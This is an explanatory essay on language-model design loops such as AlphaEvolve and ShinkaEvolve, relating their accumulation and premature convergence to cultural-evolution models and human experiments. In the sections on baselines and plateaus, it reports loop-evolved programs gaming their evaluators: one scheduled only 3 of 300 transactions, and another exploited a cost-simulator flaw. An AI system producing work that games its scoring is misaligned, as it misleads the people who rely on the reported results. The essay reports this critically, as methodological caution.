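# When LLM-driven design loops accumulate innovation and when they converge too early

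## How a language model design loop works and when it counts as accumulating

A design loop is a cycle in which a large language model proposes a change to a design, an automatic evaluator scores the changed version, and some of the scored versions are used to generate the next proposals. The design is usually a program, but can also be a prompt, an AI agent or a method for training a model. Researchers have used such loops to find mathematical constructions, speed up code for graphics processors and schedule work in data centres, and have begun to use them for AI safety research. Some runs keep improving for hundreds of steps. Others settle early on one or two ideas and refine those, although clearly better designs exist.

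Research on cultural evolution, the study of how skills and tools change as people copy one another, may help explain why some design loops accumulate innovation and others converge too early. In its models, cumulative progress depends on how faithfully people copy, how often they innovate and how many people there are. Whether those models apply to design loops depends on how the loops work and what counts as progress.

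### One turn of the loop

The best-known design loop is AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. A user gives it a starting program, which may be crude, and an evaluation function that turns any program into one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, wrote the cycle that follows as six lines of code:

1. Draw a parent from the database of stored programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
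2. Build a prompt from the parent, its scores, the other programs and the instructions.
3. Send the prompt to the language model, which returns a change.
4. Apply the change to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. Run the child through the evaluator.
6. Store the child with its scores, and start again.

Each program in this cycle is a candidate. The database is an archive of earlier candidates that can serve as parents, including some that are not the current best. The language model's weights stay fixed, so anything the loop gains from one step to the next must be stored in the archive and passed to the model through the prompt.

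The invented five-step run below illustrates the parts of the loop. The task, which is small enough to check by hand, is to place five circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

| Step | Parent | Design | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Five circles of radius 0.1 in a row | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | Rows of three and two, radius 1/6 | 0.833 |
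| 2 | 0 | One circle of 0.4 in the middle, four of 0.08 in the corners | 0.720 |
| 3 | 1 | Centres as in step 1, radius 0.2 | invalid: circles overlap |
| 4 | 2 | Smaller middle circle, larger corner circles, all 0.207 | 1.035 |
| 5 | 4 | Corner circles of 0.25, middle circle of 0.103 | 1.103 |

After step 3, the two-row design was still the best candidate. A loop that edited only its best candidate would have kept adjusting rows. This loop instead picked the design from step 2, which the archive had kept despite its lower score. The lineage of the final packing, meaning its chain of parents back to the start, is 5, 4, 2, 0, so the two-row design contributed nothing to the result despite leading for three steps. Lineages in real searches are also short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded searches of 100 steps each and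 found a median of six links between the starting program and the winner on mathematical tasks, and four on programming contests.

How likely was the lucky draw at step 4? That depends on the rule for choosing parents. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, introduced, offers several. One of them ranks the stored programs by score and picks the program of rank $r_i$ with probability

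$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

Before step 4 the archive held three valid designs, and the useful one ranked second. With $\alpha = 0$, each design has a one in three chance of being selected. The useful design's chance falls to 27% with $\alpha = 1$ and 11% with $\alpha = 3$. As $\alpha$ grows further, the rule turns into hill-climbing from the current best. ShinkaEvolve also has a rule that favours programs with few offspring.

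Many systems also split the archive into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately so that an early success on one cannot immediately crowd out the alternatives on the others. In ShinkaEvolve, all islands start from the same program and occasionally exchange members, but each island's best program stays on its island.

A real packing run follows the same pattern as the toy one. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the announcement of another open-source version of AlphaEvolve, describes a search for ways to pack 26 circles into a unit square. The starting program put the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. The loop had reached a hexagonal arrangement scoring 2.18 by generation 10 and a staggered grid scoring 2.32 by generation 100. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser instead of a formula to set the circles' positions and radii, and scored 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

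The loop had help with the last and largest idea, though. When progress stalled, the developer enlarged the population, loosened the preference for top scorers and rewrote the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. Such hints can matter a lot. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve on the same packing problem with two different prompts. It found the best bound in all three runs with its default prompt, which is full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a bare description of the task.

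### Where the comparison with evolution holds

Darwinian evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, and a design loop has a counterpart for each. The language model supplies variation, each child inherits code from its parent, and the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents handle selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop that mimics natural selection, but adds that its mutations "are not random character flips".

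A random mutation of the two-row packing would change a coordinate slightly. A language model can replace the rows with corner circles in one step, because its training data include much text about packing and its prompt contains the scores and any advice from the user. Useful changes therefore occur far more often than they would by chance. But the same model produces all the changes, and its tendencies may push many of them in the same direction.

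Copying also differs between people and design loops. People make small mistakes when they copy a tool, and a community can lose a technique when the last person who knows it dies. In a design loop, a stored program stays identical byte for byte, so losses occur only when the model writes a new program (the child) from a stored one (the parent). AlphaEvolve normally asks the model for changes as search-and-replace blocks, so everything outside the blocks survives exactly, whereas a model that rewrites the whole file may drop something useful. Copying fidelity, the share of a parent's useful features that survives in its offspring, therefore depends on the mutation operator (the model together with its prompt) and hardly at all on storage. A bad child also does little harm, because the parent remains available until a full archive evicts it.

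Descent is also looser than in animals, which have a fixed pair of parents. The prompt usually includes several programs, so the model can draw on more than one, much as a craftsman borrows from several workshops. ShinkaEvolve sometimes explicitly prompts the model to combine two of them.

### Accumulation and its baseline

A rising best score does not show that anything accumulates. Suppose each attempt is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. The expected best of $n$ draws is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 after one draw, 0.91 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, like the progress curve of a design loop, even though no draw depends on an earlier one.

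A design loop accumulates innovation when its later gains depend on earlier ones and its result is better than the best of the same number of independent attempts. In an independent attempt, the model gets only the task description, without a parent design or an archive of earlier designs.

Independent sampling is a hard baseline to beat. Gideoni and colleagues gave it and ShinkaEvolve the same $20 budget on nine mathematical problems, and sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. On circle packing, sampling scored 2.632 and ShinkaEvolve scored 2.636. A slightly richer baseline, which showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without error, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. This second baseline has inheritance but doesn't select programs by score. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so these counts could easily change if the experiment were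 repeated.

Each proposal in a loop uses more tokens (the word fragments that models process) than an independent sample, because the prompt includes the parent and part of the archive. Comparing the two at equal numbers of attempts therefore gives the loop more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 runs of three methods on five tasks and found that a proposal used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. At an equal token budget, the loops outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of method and task. They did so by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program kept improving the result. That problem asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as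 possible.

Comparing loops with sampling at equal attempts tests whether inheritance adds anything, and comparing them at equal tokens tests whether it is worth the money. On Heilbronn, the loops beat sampling on both measures, by 31% to 33% at equal attempts. The small margins on other tasks need careful interpretation. Oved and colleagues call theirs lower bounds because the loops were still improving at the budget where the pool of samples ran out. A ceiling on a task's score also limits the margin. If sampling already comes within 4% of the best known packing, no loop can win by much more than that.

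Not every small task favours sampling. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a search for programs that allocate a mobile network's capacity, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary variants kept improving. The comparison gives each method the same number of proposals but does not equalise tokens, so it supports accumulation in the sense used here but leaves open how the methods compare at equal token use.

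None of this means much if a program can score well without doing the task. The most impressive result in the analysis by Oved and colleagues was a scheduling program that scored five times as high as the sampling baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. Once they required complete schedules, the advantage at equal tokens fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

### Counting the ideas in play

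A principle is the design idea behind a family of candidates that differ in detail. To tell whether a search has narrowed, we have to count its principles, but a plain count misleads. If 49 of the 50 candidates in an archive share one principle and the last follows another, the plain count is two, even though the search has nearly abandoned the second principle.

Entropy corrects for this. If $\pi_p$ is the share of candidates that follow principle $p$, the entropy is

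$$H = -\sum_p \pi_p \ln \pi_p,$$

and the effective number of principles is $e^H$. For shares of 0.98 and 0.02 the entropy is about 0.098, which gives an effective number of about 1.1. An even split of 25 and 25 gives exactly 2. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, use this measure to diagnose searches that have become stuck.

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is in bits and the effective number of approaches is $2^H$. Nine agents on nine different approaches have an entropy of 3.17 bits and an effective number of 9. If seven of them share one approach and the other two each take a different one, the entropy drops to 0.99 bits and the effective number to about 2. This matters for automated safety research, where laboratories hope to run many agents in parallel on one problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, did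 this with nine. If all nine pursue a single idea, they cost about nine times as much as one agent but explore little more than it would alone.

The number is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. Ran and colleagues sorted molecules by scaffold, the core structure left after removing the side groups. PiEvo, an optimiser that keeps an explicit list of principles, still had about 31 effective scaffolds among its top 50 molecules at the end of an average run. In one of those runs, however, 90% of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building molecules around large rings, and the run stalled well short of the best known molecule.

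### Plateaus and two kinds of convergence

Diversity collapse, a fall in the number of distinct ideas, can result from success. After step 5 of the toy run, a sensible loop would fill its archive with variants of the corner design. If no better packing of five circles exists, this is benign convergence, meaning that the search has narrowed around designs at or near the best known result. If the loop could still find a clearly better packing with its remaining budget, the same narrowing is premature convergence. A plateau, a period in which the best score stops rising, can accompany either kind of convergence.

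To test this distinction, Ran and colleagues report strong support for a harmful collapse only when a run ends well short of a reference solution that someone has achieved, has narrowed to few principles, and stopped making real progress with at least 30% of its budget unspent. Two of their tasks, both about code for graphics processors, show why measuring diversity is not enough to identify a harmful collapse. On RMSNorm, a routine that rescales numbers inside a language model, 24 of 25 runs ended with an effective number of at most two ways of organising the computation, yet all 25 produced code that ran in less than half the time of the expert's code. On a routine for the attention step of a language model, 19 of 20 runs ended just as narrow, but their code took at least twice as long as the expert's and they had stalled early.

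The test's main weakness is that it needs a reference. For an open problem there may be none, and "benign" then means only that nobody has done better yet. A reference can also be false. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran a method called AdaEvolve forty times on Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between data centres. The best result across the forty runs stopped improving at step 83 of 200. A rival method, EvoX, scored 14% higher, which made AdaEvolve's plateau look premature. But the same team later audited the programs and found that the top EvoX program had exploited a flaw in the cost simulator. Without that exploit, both methods scored about 5% above independent sampling at equal token budgets, which removed most of the evidence that AdaEvolve's plateau was premature.

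## Mathematical models of copying, innovation and population size

How far a lineage improves depends on what each new version loses and what it adds. Models of cultural evolution describe this relationship mathematically. Researchers built them to explain stone tools, fishing gear and languages, so some of their assumptions fail for a design loop.

### How copying fidelity limits a lineage

Suppose a design has $C(t)$ useful features in generation $t$. Each copy keeps a fraction $f$ of them, and each generation adds $v$ new ones:

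$$C(t+1) = f\,C(t) + v.$$

Growth stops when the losses, $(1-f)C$, equal the gains, $v$. That happens at

$$C^* = \frac{v}{1-f}.$$

With one new feature per generation, a copying fidelity of 0.95 gives a ceiling of 20 features, a fidelity of 0.99 gives a ceiling of 100, and perfect copying removes the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 20 to 100 without better copying would require five new features per generation.

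A lineage may take a long time to get near its ceiling, though. The remaining distance halves about every 14 generations at a fidelity of 0.95 and every 69 at 0.99. A lineage that starts with nothing has 5.3 features after six generations at the lower fidelity and 5.9 at the higher one, a difference of about 10%. Doubling the innovation rate would double either number, so innovation matters more than fidelity in a lineage that is this short and starts with nothing. Six generations is a realistic length, since it was the median in the mathematical searches that Pelleriti and colleagues examined. Fidelity matters more when the starting program is already good. A lineage that starts with 50 useful features has 42 after six generations at a fidelity of 0.95 and 53 at 0.99.

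Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared fidelity with several kinds of innovation in a richer simulation. Their population can invent up to ten simple traits from scratch and starts with two of them. At each step, with fixed probabilities, the population invents another simple trait, combines two existing traits into a new one, modifies a trait, or loses one. A new combination or modification is about as useful as the trait it came from, with some random variation, and the population tends to lose its less useful traits first. Each run lasted 5,000 events, with ten runs per setting. Lewis and Laland then combined the number, complexity and usefulness of the surviving traits into a single measure of cumulative culture.

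The loss rate is a proxy for copying fidelity, because traits that people copy faithfully last longer. It alone explained 75% of the variation in the measure. Combination explained 30% and modification 10%, while invention from scratch had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it became much richer as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

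That threshold follows partly from arithmetic, because each event adds at most one trait or removes one, so the stock cannot keep growing if most events are losses. The probabilities also add up to 1, so a lower loss rate automatically means more innovation. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second set of simulations in which the rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most, although modification now had a larger effect than combination. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, likewise hold that cumulative culture probably depends far more on preserving information than on refining it.

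The result applies only partly to design loops. Individuals in the simulation cannot create a complex, highly useful trait from scratch, an assumption Lewis and Laland defend by noting that the history of technology offers little evidence of inventors who did so. A language model can come much closer to this, for instance by writing a complete numerical optimiser in one step. A loop with an archive also has an unusually low loss rate, which the simulation suggests can be a drawback. When losses were rare and modifications frequent, the population built up a large stock of variants, many of them poor, and never settled on a best approach. A loop whose archive keeps everything may do the same unless it has a good rule for choosing parents.

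Copying fidelity may matter less when innovators can combine existing designs. In the simulations of *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?*, agents solve problems by modifying, combining and passing on technologies. Low information loss was necessary only when progress came from incremental changes. When agents could also combine technologies, a higher loss rate helped.

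Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated a task with ten steps and ten options per step. An option's value depends on the choices made at the two previous steps, and in the hard version a mismatch destroys most of that value. Learners differ in how far ahead they look, and the most capable compare 1,000 combinations at a time. On easy tasks, every way of learning did about equally well. On hard tasks, the best populations consisted of highly capable learners who rarely worked out their own solutions and mostly recombined existing ones. This result is encouraging for loops that show the model several earlier programs, if those programs differ enough to be worth combining.

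### How population size can offset copying losses

The linear model takes the innovation rate as given. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, derived progress from the number of people who try to learn a skill. In his model, $N$ learners copy the most skilled person, whose skill is $z_h$. Most end up less skilled, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak, the most common result, lies $a$ below the skill of the person copied, and $b$ sets the spread. A skill that is hard to copy has a large $a$. When learners draw very different conclusions from the same demonstration, $b$ is large. The probability that one learner ends up at or below skill $z$ is

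$$F(z) = \exp\left(-e^{-(z - z_h + a)/b}\right).$$

The probability that all $N$ learners end up at or below $z$ is this expression to the power $N$:

$$F(z)^N = \exp\left(-e^{-(z - z_h + a - b\ln N)/b}\right).$$

This is the same curve shifted upwards by $b \ln N$. The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies $0.577b$ above its peak, so the best of the $N$ learners reaches $z_h - a + b(0.577 + \ln N)$ on average. The next generation copies that learner, and skill therefore changes in each generation by

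$$\Delta z = -a + b\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Copying errors pull skill down by $a$, and having many learners to choose from pushes it up. The two effects balance at the threshold population

$$N^* = e^{\,a/b - 0.577}.$$

For $a/b = 5$, a group needs more than about 83 learners to improve the skill from generation to generation. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, even though everyone copies the best person available. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, to about 616 learners for $a/b = 7$ and 4,550 for $a/b = 9$.

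Henrich used the model to explain how Tasmanian technology changed after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Bone tools and fish bones are common in the island's early archaeological record and later disappear, yet stone tools improved somewhat over the same period. Henrich estimated that 800 to 1,000 people were learning a given craft. By the formula, a population of 800 can still improve a skill with $a/b = 7$ but will lose one with $a/b = 9$, so the Tasmanians could have refined their easier crafts while their hardest ones decayed.

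### The dispute over the archaeological evidence

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the assumptions of the model and the evidence for it. They argue there is no good reason to think that people in ancient populations copied their most skilled member. In small-scale societies today, people seem to learn mostly from their parents. If everyone in the model copies a parent or the majority, population size has no effect on skill. If they copy at random, population size has an effect only within a certain range.

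The Tasmanian record is also less clear than Henrich's account suggests. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end to a point. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which is harder. The model predicts the opposite, that a population loses the harder skills and keeps the easier ones.

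Broader comparisons also provide little evidence for the model. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Two supported an effect of population size, one in 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other in 45 small-scale food-producing societies. The other six found no effect. Neither of the two positive studies controlled for specialisation, although larger societies tend to have more specialists, who can master harder crafts.

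Henrich's paper partly answers the objection about learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and a parent otherwise, the change per generation is $p$ times what it was in the original model. Progress and decline both slow down, but the threshold between them stays the same. The objection therefore defeats the model only if nobody copies the best person. Defenders of the model also replied that the critics had ignored findings that link population size to linguistic complexity and to rates of innovation.

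Despite the dispute, the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) still gives population size a key role, along with the pattern of contacts between people, and cites Tasmania as the well-known example of loss. But because six of eight controlled comparisons count against it, population size looks like a poor general explanation of the archaeological record. Laboratory experiments can test the model more directly, but Miu and Morgan note that these results also conflict.

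Much of this critique does not apply to design loops. A loop's builder decides how it selects parents, and a rule such as ShinkaEvolve's with a large $\alpha$ comes close to always copying the best. The evaluator's score also replaces the disputed measures of complexity. In these respects Henrich's model describes a design loop better than it describes the foragers he built it for. The model is wrong for most loops in another respect, because its learners replace the person they copied, whereas most loops keep the parent.

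### What changes when the loop keeps the parent

The calculation here extends Henrich's model and does not appear in his paper. Suppose that a loop generates $N$ children from its best program and adopts the best child only if it scores higher than the parent. The best score can then never fall, and the threshold population disappears, because even a single child per generation will produce an improvement eventually. How long is "eventually"? The probability that at least one of $N$ independent children beats the parent is

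$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-N e^{-a/b}\right).$$

With $a/b = 5$, a single child improves on its parent about 0.7% of the time, and at least one child in a batch of nine does so about 6% of the time. The loop therefore improves the design about once every 17 generations, by about $b$ on average, which is a gain of about $0.06b$ per generation. If the best of the nine children always had to replace the parent, as in Henrich's model, the design would lose about $2.2b$ per generation.

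| $a/b$ | Threshold population if children replace the parent | Chance that the best of nine children beats a kept parent | Average wait for an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 70% | 1.4 generations |
| 5 | 83 | 6% | 17 generations |
| 7 | 616 | 0.8% | 122 generations |
| 9 | 4,550 | 0.1% | 901 generations |

Keeping the parent thus replaces the threshold with a waiting time that grows roughly exponentially with $a/b$. Someone who watches a loop with $a/b = 9$ for a few hundred generations will probably see no improvement and conclude that the search has converged, although improvements remain possible. The ratio is also likely to rise during a run, because a crude starting program is easy to improve, while most changes to a highly tuned one make it worse. A plateau can therefore appear without any fall in diversity.

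These numbers rest on two assumptions that simplify a real loop. The first is that the evaluator gives a program the same score every time; otherwise, the best score can fall. With noisy scores, the loop may keep a program that scored well by chance and then reject better children. The second is the Gumbel distribution, whose long upper tail affects the percentages. Henrich got the same qualitative result with a logistic distribution, whose upper tail is similar. A normal distribution has a thinner tail, so very large improvements would be rarer.

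### Why correlated attempts are worth less

In all these formulas, $N$ counts independent attempts. Nine children that one language model writes from nearly the same prompt may be far from independent. In an extreme case, they fall into two groups, and every child within a group gets the same result. The best of nine is then the best of two, so the effective population size is two.

The difference can reverse the direction of change. Take an easier task with $a/b = 2$ and let the children replace the parent. By Henrich's formula, nine independent attempts gain $0.77b$ per generation:

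$$-2b + b\,(0.577 + \ln 9) = 0.77b.$$

If the nine are worth only two independent attempts, the design loses $0.73b$ per generation:

$$-2b + b\,(0.577 + \ln 2) = -0.73b.$$

Keeping the parent prevents the decline but does not restore the speed. Extending the earlier calculation to this case gives an average gain per generation of $0.93b$ with nine independent attempts and $0.25b$ with nine that are equivalent to only two independent ones. The chance of any improvement in a generation falls from 70% to 24%.

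Real attempts usually lie between these extremes. In the earlier example of nine agents with an effective number of about two approaches, the seven agents that share an idea can still differ in how well they carry it out, and one may fix a bug that the other six cannot. The effective population size is then probably above two but below nine. It is closer to nine the more success on the task depends on execution rather than on the idea.

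Larger batches help only if they include new attempts. Going from 9 to 90 independent children raises the expected best result by $b \ln 10$, or about $2.3b$. If the 81 extra children duplicate the first 9, the expected best result does not change.

Henrich also points out that when a skill is hard to copy but learners tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, $a$ is large and $b$ is small. Nine children can be statistically independent and still all be similar, because the model makes only small changes to the parent. When $a/b$ is 2, halving $b$ raises the ratio to 4 and the threshold population from about 4 to about 31. A loop can therefore slow down because its attempts duplicate one another or because they all stay close to the parent, and adding more of the same attempts is a poor remedy for either.

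### How repeated copying brings out a learner's bias

Attempts by the same language model correlate partly because they share its preferences. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes how shared preferences affect a long chain of copies. In iterated learning, each learner learns a language from sentences the previous learner produced, then produces sentences for the next. The learners in this model follow Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, which gives each possible language a probability before they hear any sentences. They then update the prior according to how well each language explains the sentences they hear, which gives the posterior, and pick a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability.

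After many generations, the probability that a learner speaks a particular language equals that language's prior probability. The language at the start of the chain makes no difference in the end, nor does the amount of data that each learner receives, although more data can make the drift slower. The proof is short. Suppose the languages $h$ in one generation already follow the prior $P(h)$. The sentences $d$ that they produce then occur with overall probability $P(d)$, and the next learner picks language $h$ with probability

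$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

So once the chain matches the prior, it stays there. A standard theorem about Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, guarantees that the chain converges to the prior from any starting point as long as it cannot become trapped or cycle forever. Intuitively, the first language's influence fades because it enters the chain only once, while the prior acts again at every link.

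A chain with two designs shows how quickly this can happen. A learner who copies design A switches to B with probability 0.1, and a learner who copies B switches to A with probability 0.4. In the long run, the share of A is the rate of switching to A divided by the sum of the two rates:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.8.$$

The distance from that share halves at every step, because $1 - 0.1 - 0.4 = 0.5$.

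| Step | Probability of A, starting from A | Probability of A, starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 75% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 77.5% |

After five steps it hardly matters where the chain began. The calculation doesn't include design quality, so the chain would still spend 80% of its time on A even if B were a far better design.

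If learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between generations, and a mild preference for one language can lead to its being chosen almost all the time. As an illustration, we can apply the two-language example of Griffiths and Kalish to learners whose prior gives A 60% and B 40%. If half of the data fits both languages equally well and the other half points to the right one 95% of the time, learners who sample end up with A 60% of the time. Learners who always choose the most probable language pick A whenever the data are uninformative, and they end up with A about 95% of the time.

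This matters for language models because they have biases too, and when they repeatedly rewrite a text without selection, they tend to return to certain attractors. Selection can change where they end up. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained models on their predecessors' output for ten generations. Only filtering the text by quality preserved its systematic structure, while random filtering did not.

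The chain of Griffiths and Kalish has no evaluator, but we can add one to the two-design example. Suppose B is the better design and the loop rejects any child that is worse than its parent. The loop then never switches from B to A, and a run that starts with A still has A after $n$ steps with probability $0.9^n$, which is 35% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. The evaluator changes the long-run result from 80% A to 100% B.

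The model's preferences still determine how long this takes. If the model proposes B only once in a thousand attempts, a 200-step run has an 82% chance of never producing it. An evaluator can choose only among the designs the model proposes, so a strong enough preference can look like convergence to the best design. If A and B score equally and the loop accepts ties, the chain is again at A 80% of the time.

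### When inheritance uses up the budget

The models so far assume that inheriting knowledge introduces errors but takes no time or effort. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argued that people have more to learn as knowledge accumulates, which leaves them less time to add to it. In his clearest example, British students learn the main ideas of mathematics in roughly the order people discovered them, and even at master's level they learn nothing discovered after about 1900.

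Mesoudi first changed Henrich's equation so that the loss grows with the average skill already accumulated:

$$\Delta z = -a z + b\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Skill then stops growing at

$$z_{\max} = \frac{b}{a}\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

This is the linear accumulation model again, with a fidelity of $1-a$ and an innovation rate of $b(0.577 + \ln N)$. Population size affects only the innovation rate, which grows with the logarithm of $N$. With Mesoudi's values of $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.05$ and $N = 100$, skill in Henrich's original model rises by 0.06 per generation indefinitely. In the modified version it levels off at 1.30, and ten times as many learners would raise that ceiling only to 1.87.

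His second model follows individual learners, each with a fixed amount of effort, set at 1,000 units in the basic version. Copying a trait takes 5 units and each attempt at inventing one takes 10. Learners must acquire traits in order, much as algebra comes before calculus, and can innovate only with the effort left after copying. A learner who inherits 100 traits uses 500 units to copy them and has enough left for 50 attempts at inventing new ones. With 150 inherited traits, 25 attempts remain, and with 200 there are none.

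Larger populations reached a higher ceiling in this model, but only up to a point. Each level of the sequence has 100 possible traits. When learners could pick the best trait at every level from anyone in the previous generation, increasing the population beyond about 100 raised the ceiling almost no further, since someone had usually found the best trait already. Adding learners also doesn't ease the main constraint, which is each individual's own budget.

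A language model does not have to relearn a stored program in this way, but it must process the program in its prompt at every step, so a proposal in a loop uses several times as many tokens as an independent sample. If the budget is in tokens, a longer parent program means fewer children. Running more agents in parallel does not help an agent whose prompt is full.

The ceiling in Mesoudi's model also depends on how learners copy. It was lower when they copied everything from the most successful individual than when they chose the best trait at each level separately. Successful individuals also carry some poor traits, which spread along with the good ones. Easier innovation could make this worse, because one person could invent several traits in a lifetime, good and bad, and pass them all on together. A design loop that accepts or rejects whole programs has the same problem. If a new program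 has four helpful changes and one harmful one, and its score goes up, the loop keeps all five. Unlike Mesoudi's learners, a language model can repair the harmful change later, but by then other parts of the program may depend on it.

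## Human experiments on cumulative design

Henrich's equation predicts that learners make faster progress when they have more people to copy from. Laboratory tests of this prediction have produced conflicting results, largely because some let participants ignore the worse designs and others did not. Other experiments vary who can see whose work and how intuitive the best design is to participants. The closest human counterpart to a design loop is a series of programming contests in which everyone could copy, edit and resubmit everyone else's scored code.

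### More predecessors to copy from

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. Most worked in chains of eight generations. From the second generation on, each student studied planes from one, two or four predecessors, for 90 seconds per plane, and learned how far each plane had flown. The experimenters then took the planes away and gave the student five minutes to fold a new one. For comparison, 31 students worked alone and folded eight planes each, studying their previous plane before each new attempt.

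| Condition | Change in average flight distance over eight generations |
|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors | +0.22 m |
| Four predecessors | −0.23 m |

Only the first two conditions showed a statistically significant improvement. Yet students with more predecessors had better material to work from, since the best of four first-generation planes usually flew further than a single one. Fay and colleagues suspect that these students had too much to remember. People can hold about four items in mind at once, and one plane, its distance and the way to fold it already make up three. Students in every condition copied the longer-flying planes more closely than the others, but new planes resembled the old ones less as the number of predecessors grew.

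That last finding is weaker than it looks because the similarity ratings compare each new plane with every plane the student had seen. A student who copied one of four planes perfectly would still get a low average. Students may also have combined features from several planes, which would lower the resemblance to each one. Planes did have more folds when there were more predecessors.

In 2013, Maxime Derex and three colleagues found the opposite effect of group size. They showed players how to draw a simple virtual arrowhead and a complex virtual fishing net, then had them improve both in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players were 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools and to keep making both kinds, and their tools were less likely to deteriorate.

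Much of this advantage came from larger groups having more chances to succeed. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a single player would make only arrowheads, and not the net, with probability 0.80. If players succeed or fail independently, the chance that nobody in a group of $n$ makes the net is $0.8^n$. That is 64% for two players, 41% for four, 17% for eight and 3% for sixteen, and the actual groups matched these figures well. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, had reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex objected that their method works only if players do not influence one another, yet their conclusion implied that group size changes how individuals behave. The share of individuals who made the net rose slightly with group size, but not significantly. The data therefore support the claim that larger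 groups were more likely to make the net, but provide little evidence that their members became more or less skilled.

Larger populations seem to help when learners don't have to rely on memory to sort good designs from bad ones. Derex's players saw a ranking by score and chose one design to study, as in Henrich's model, while the students with paper planes had to study every design. In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi therefore reject the paper-plane result as a test of that model. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues agree that larger populations may help once people can filter out poor designs, and suggest that written records could also reduce the load on memory.

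### Why partly separated groups got further

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept the group size at six and varied who could see whose work. Each of the 144 participants had 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. They started with six ingredients, which allow 56 combinations. One of these combinations unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. A1 led to A2 and A3, B1 led to B2 and B3, and each step brought higher scores. To get past the third level, players had to combine A3 with B3.

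In 12 fully connected groups, each player saw the other five players' results after every trial. Another 12 groups were split into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players in these groups saw only their partner's work. After that, individual players visited other pairs for three trials at a time.

None of the fully connected groups discovered both A3 and B3. Seven of the partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them.

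The fully connected groups failed because their members copied success quickly. A player who found A1 outscored everyone still using the basic ingredients, and in almost 70% of cases participants adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. Once a whole group had A2, starting on the B path meant accepting lower scores for a while, which the players avoided. These groups produced their best remedy after 35 trials on average, halfway through the experiment. The separate pairs had the same incentives, but different pairs could settle on different paths, and a visit between pairs then brought A3 and B3 together.

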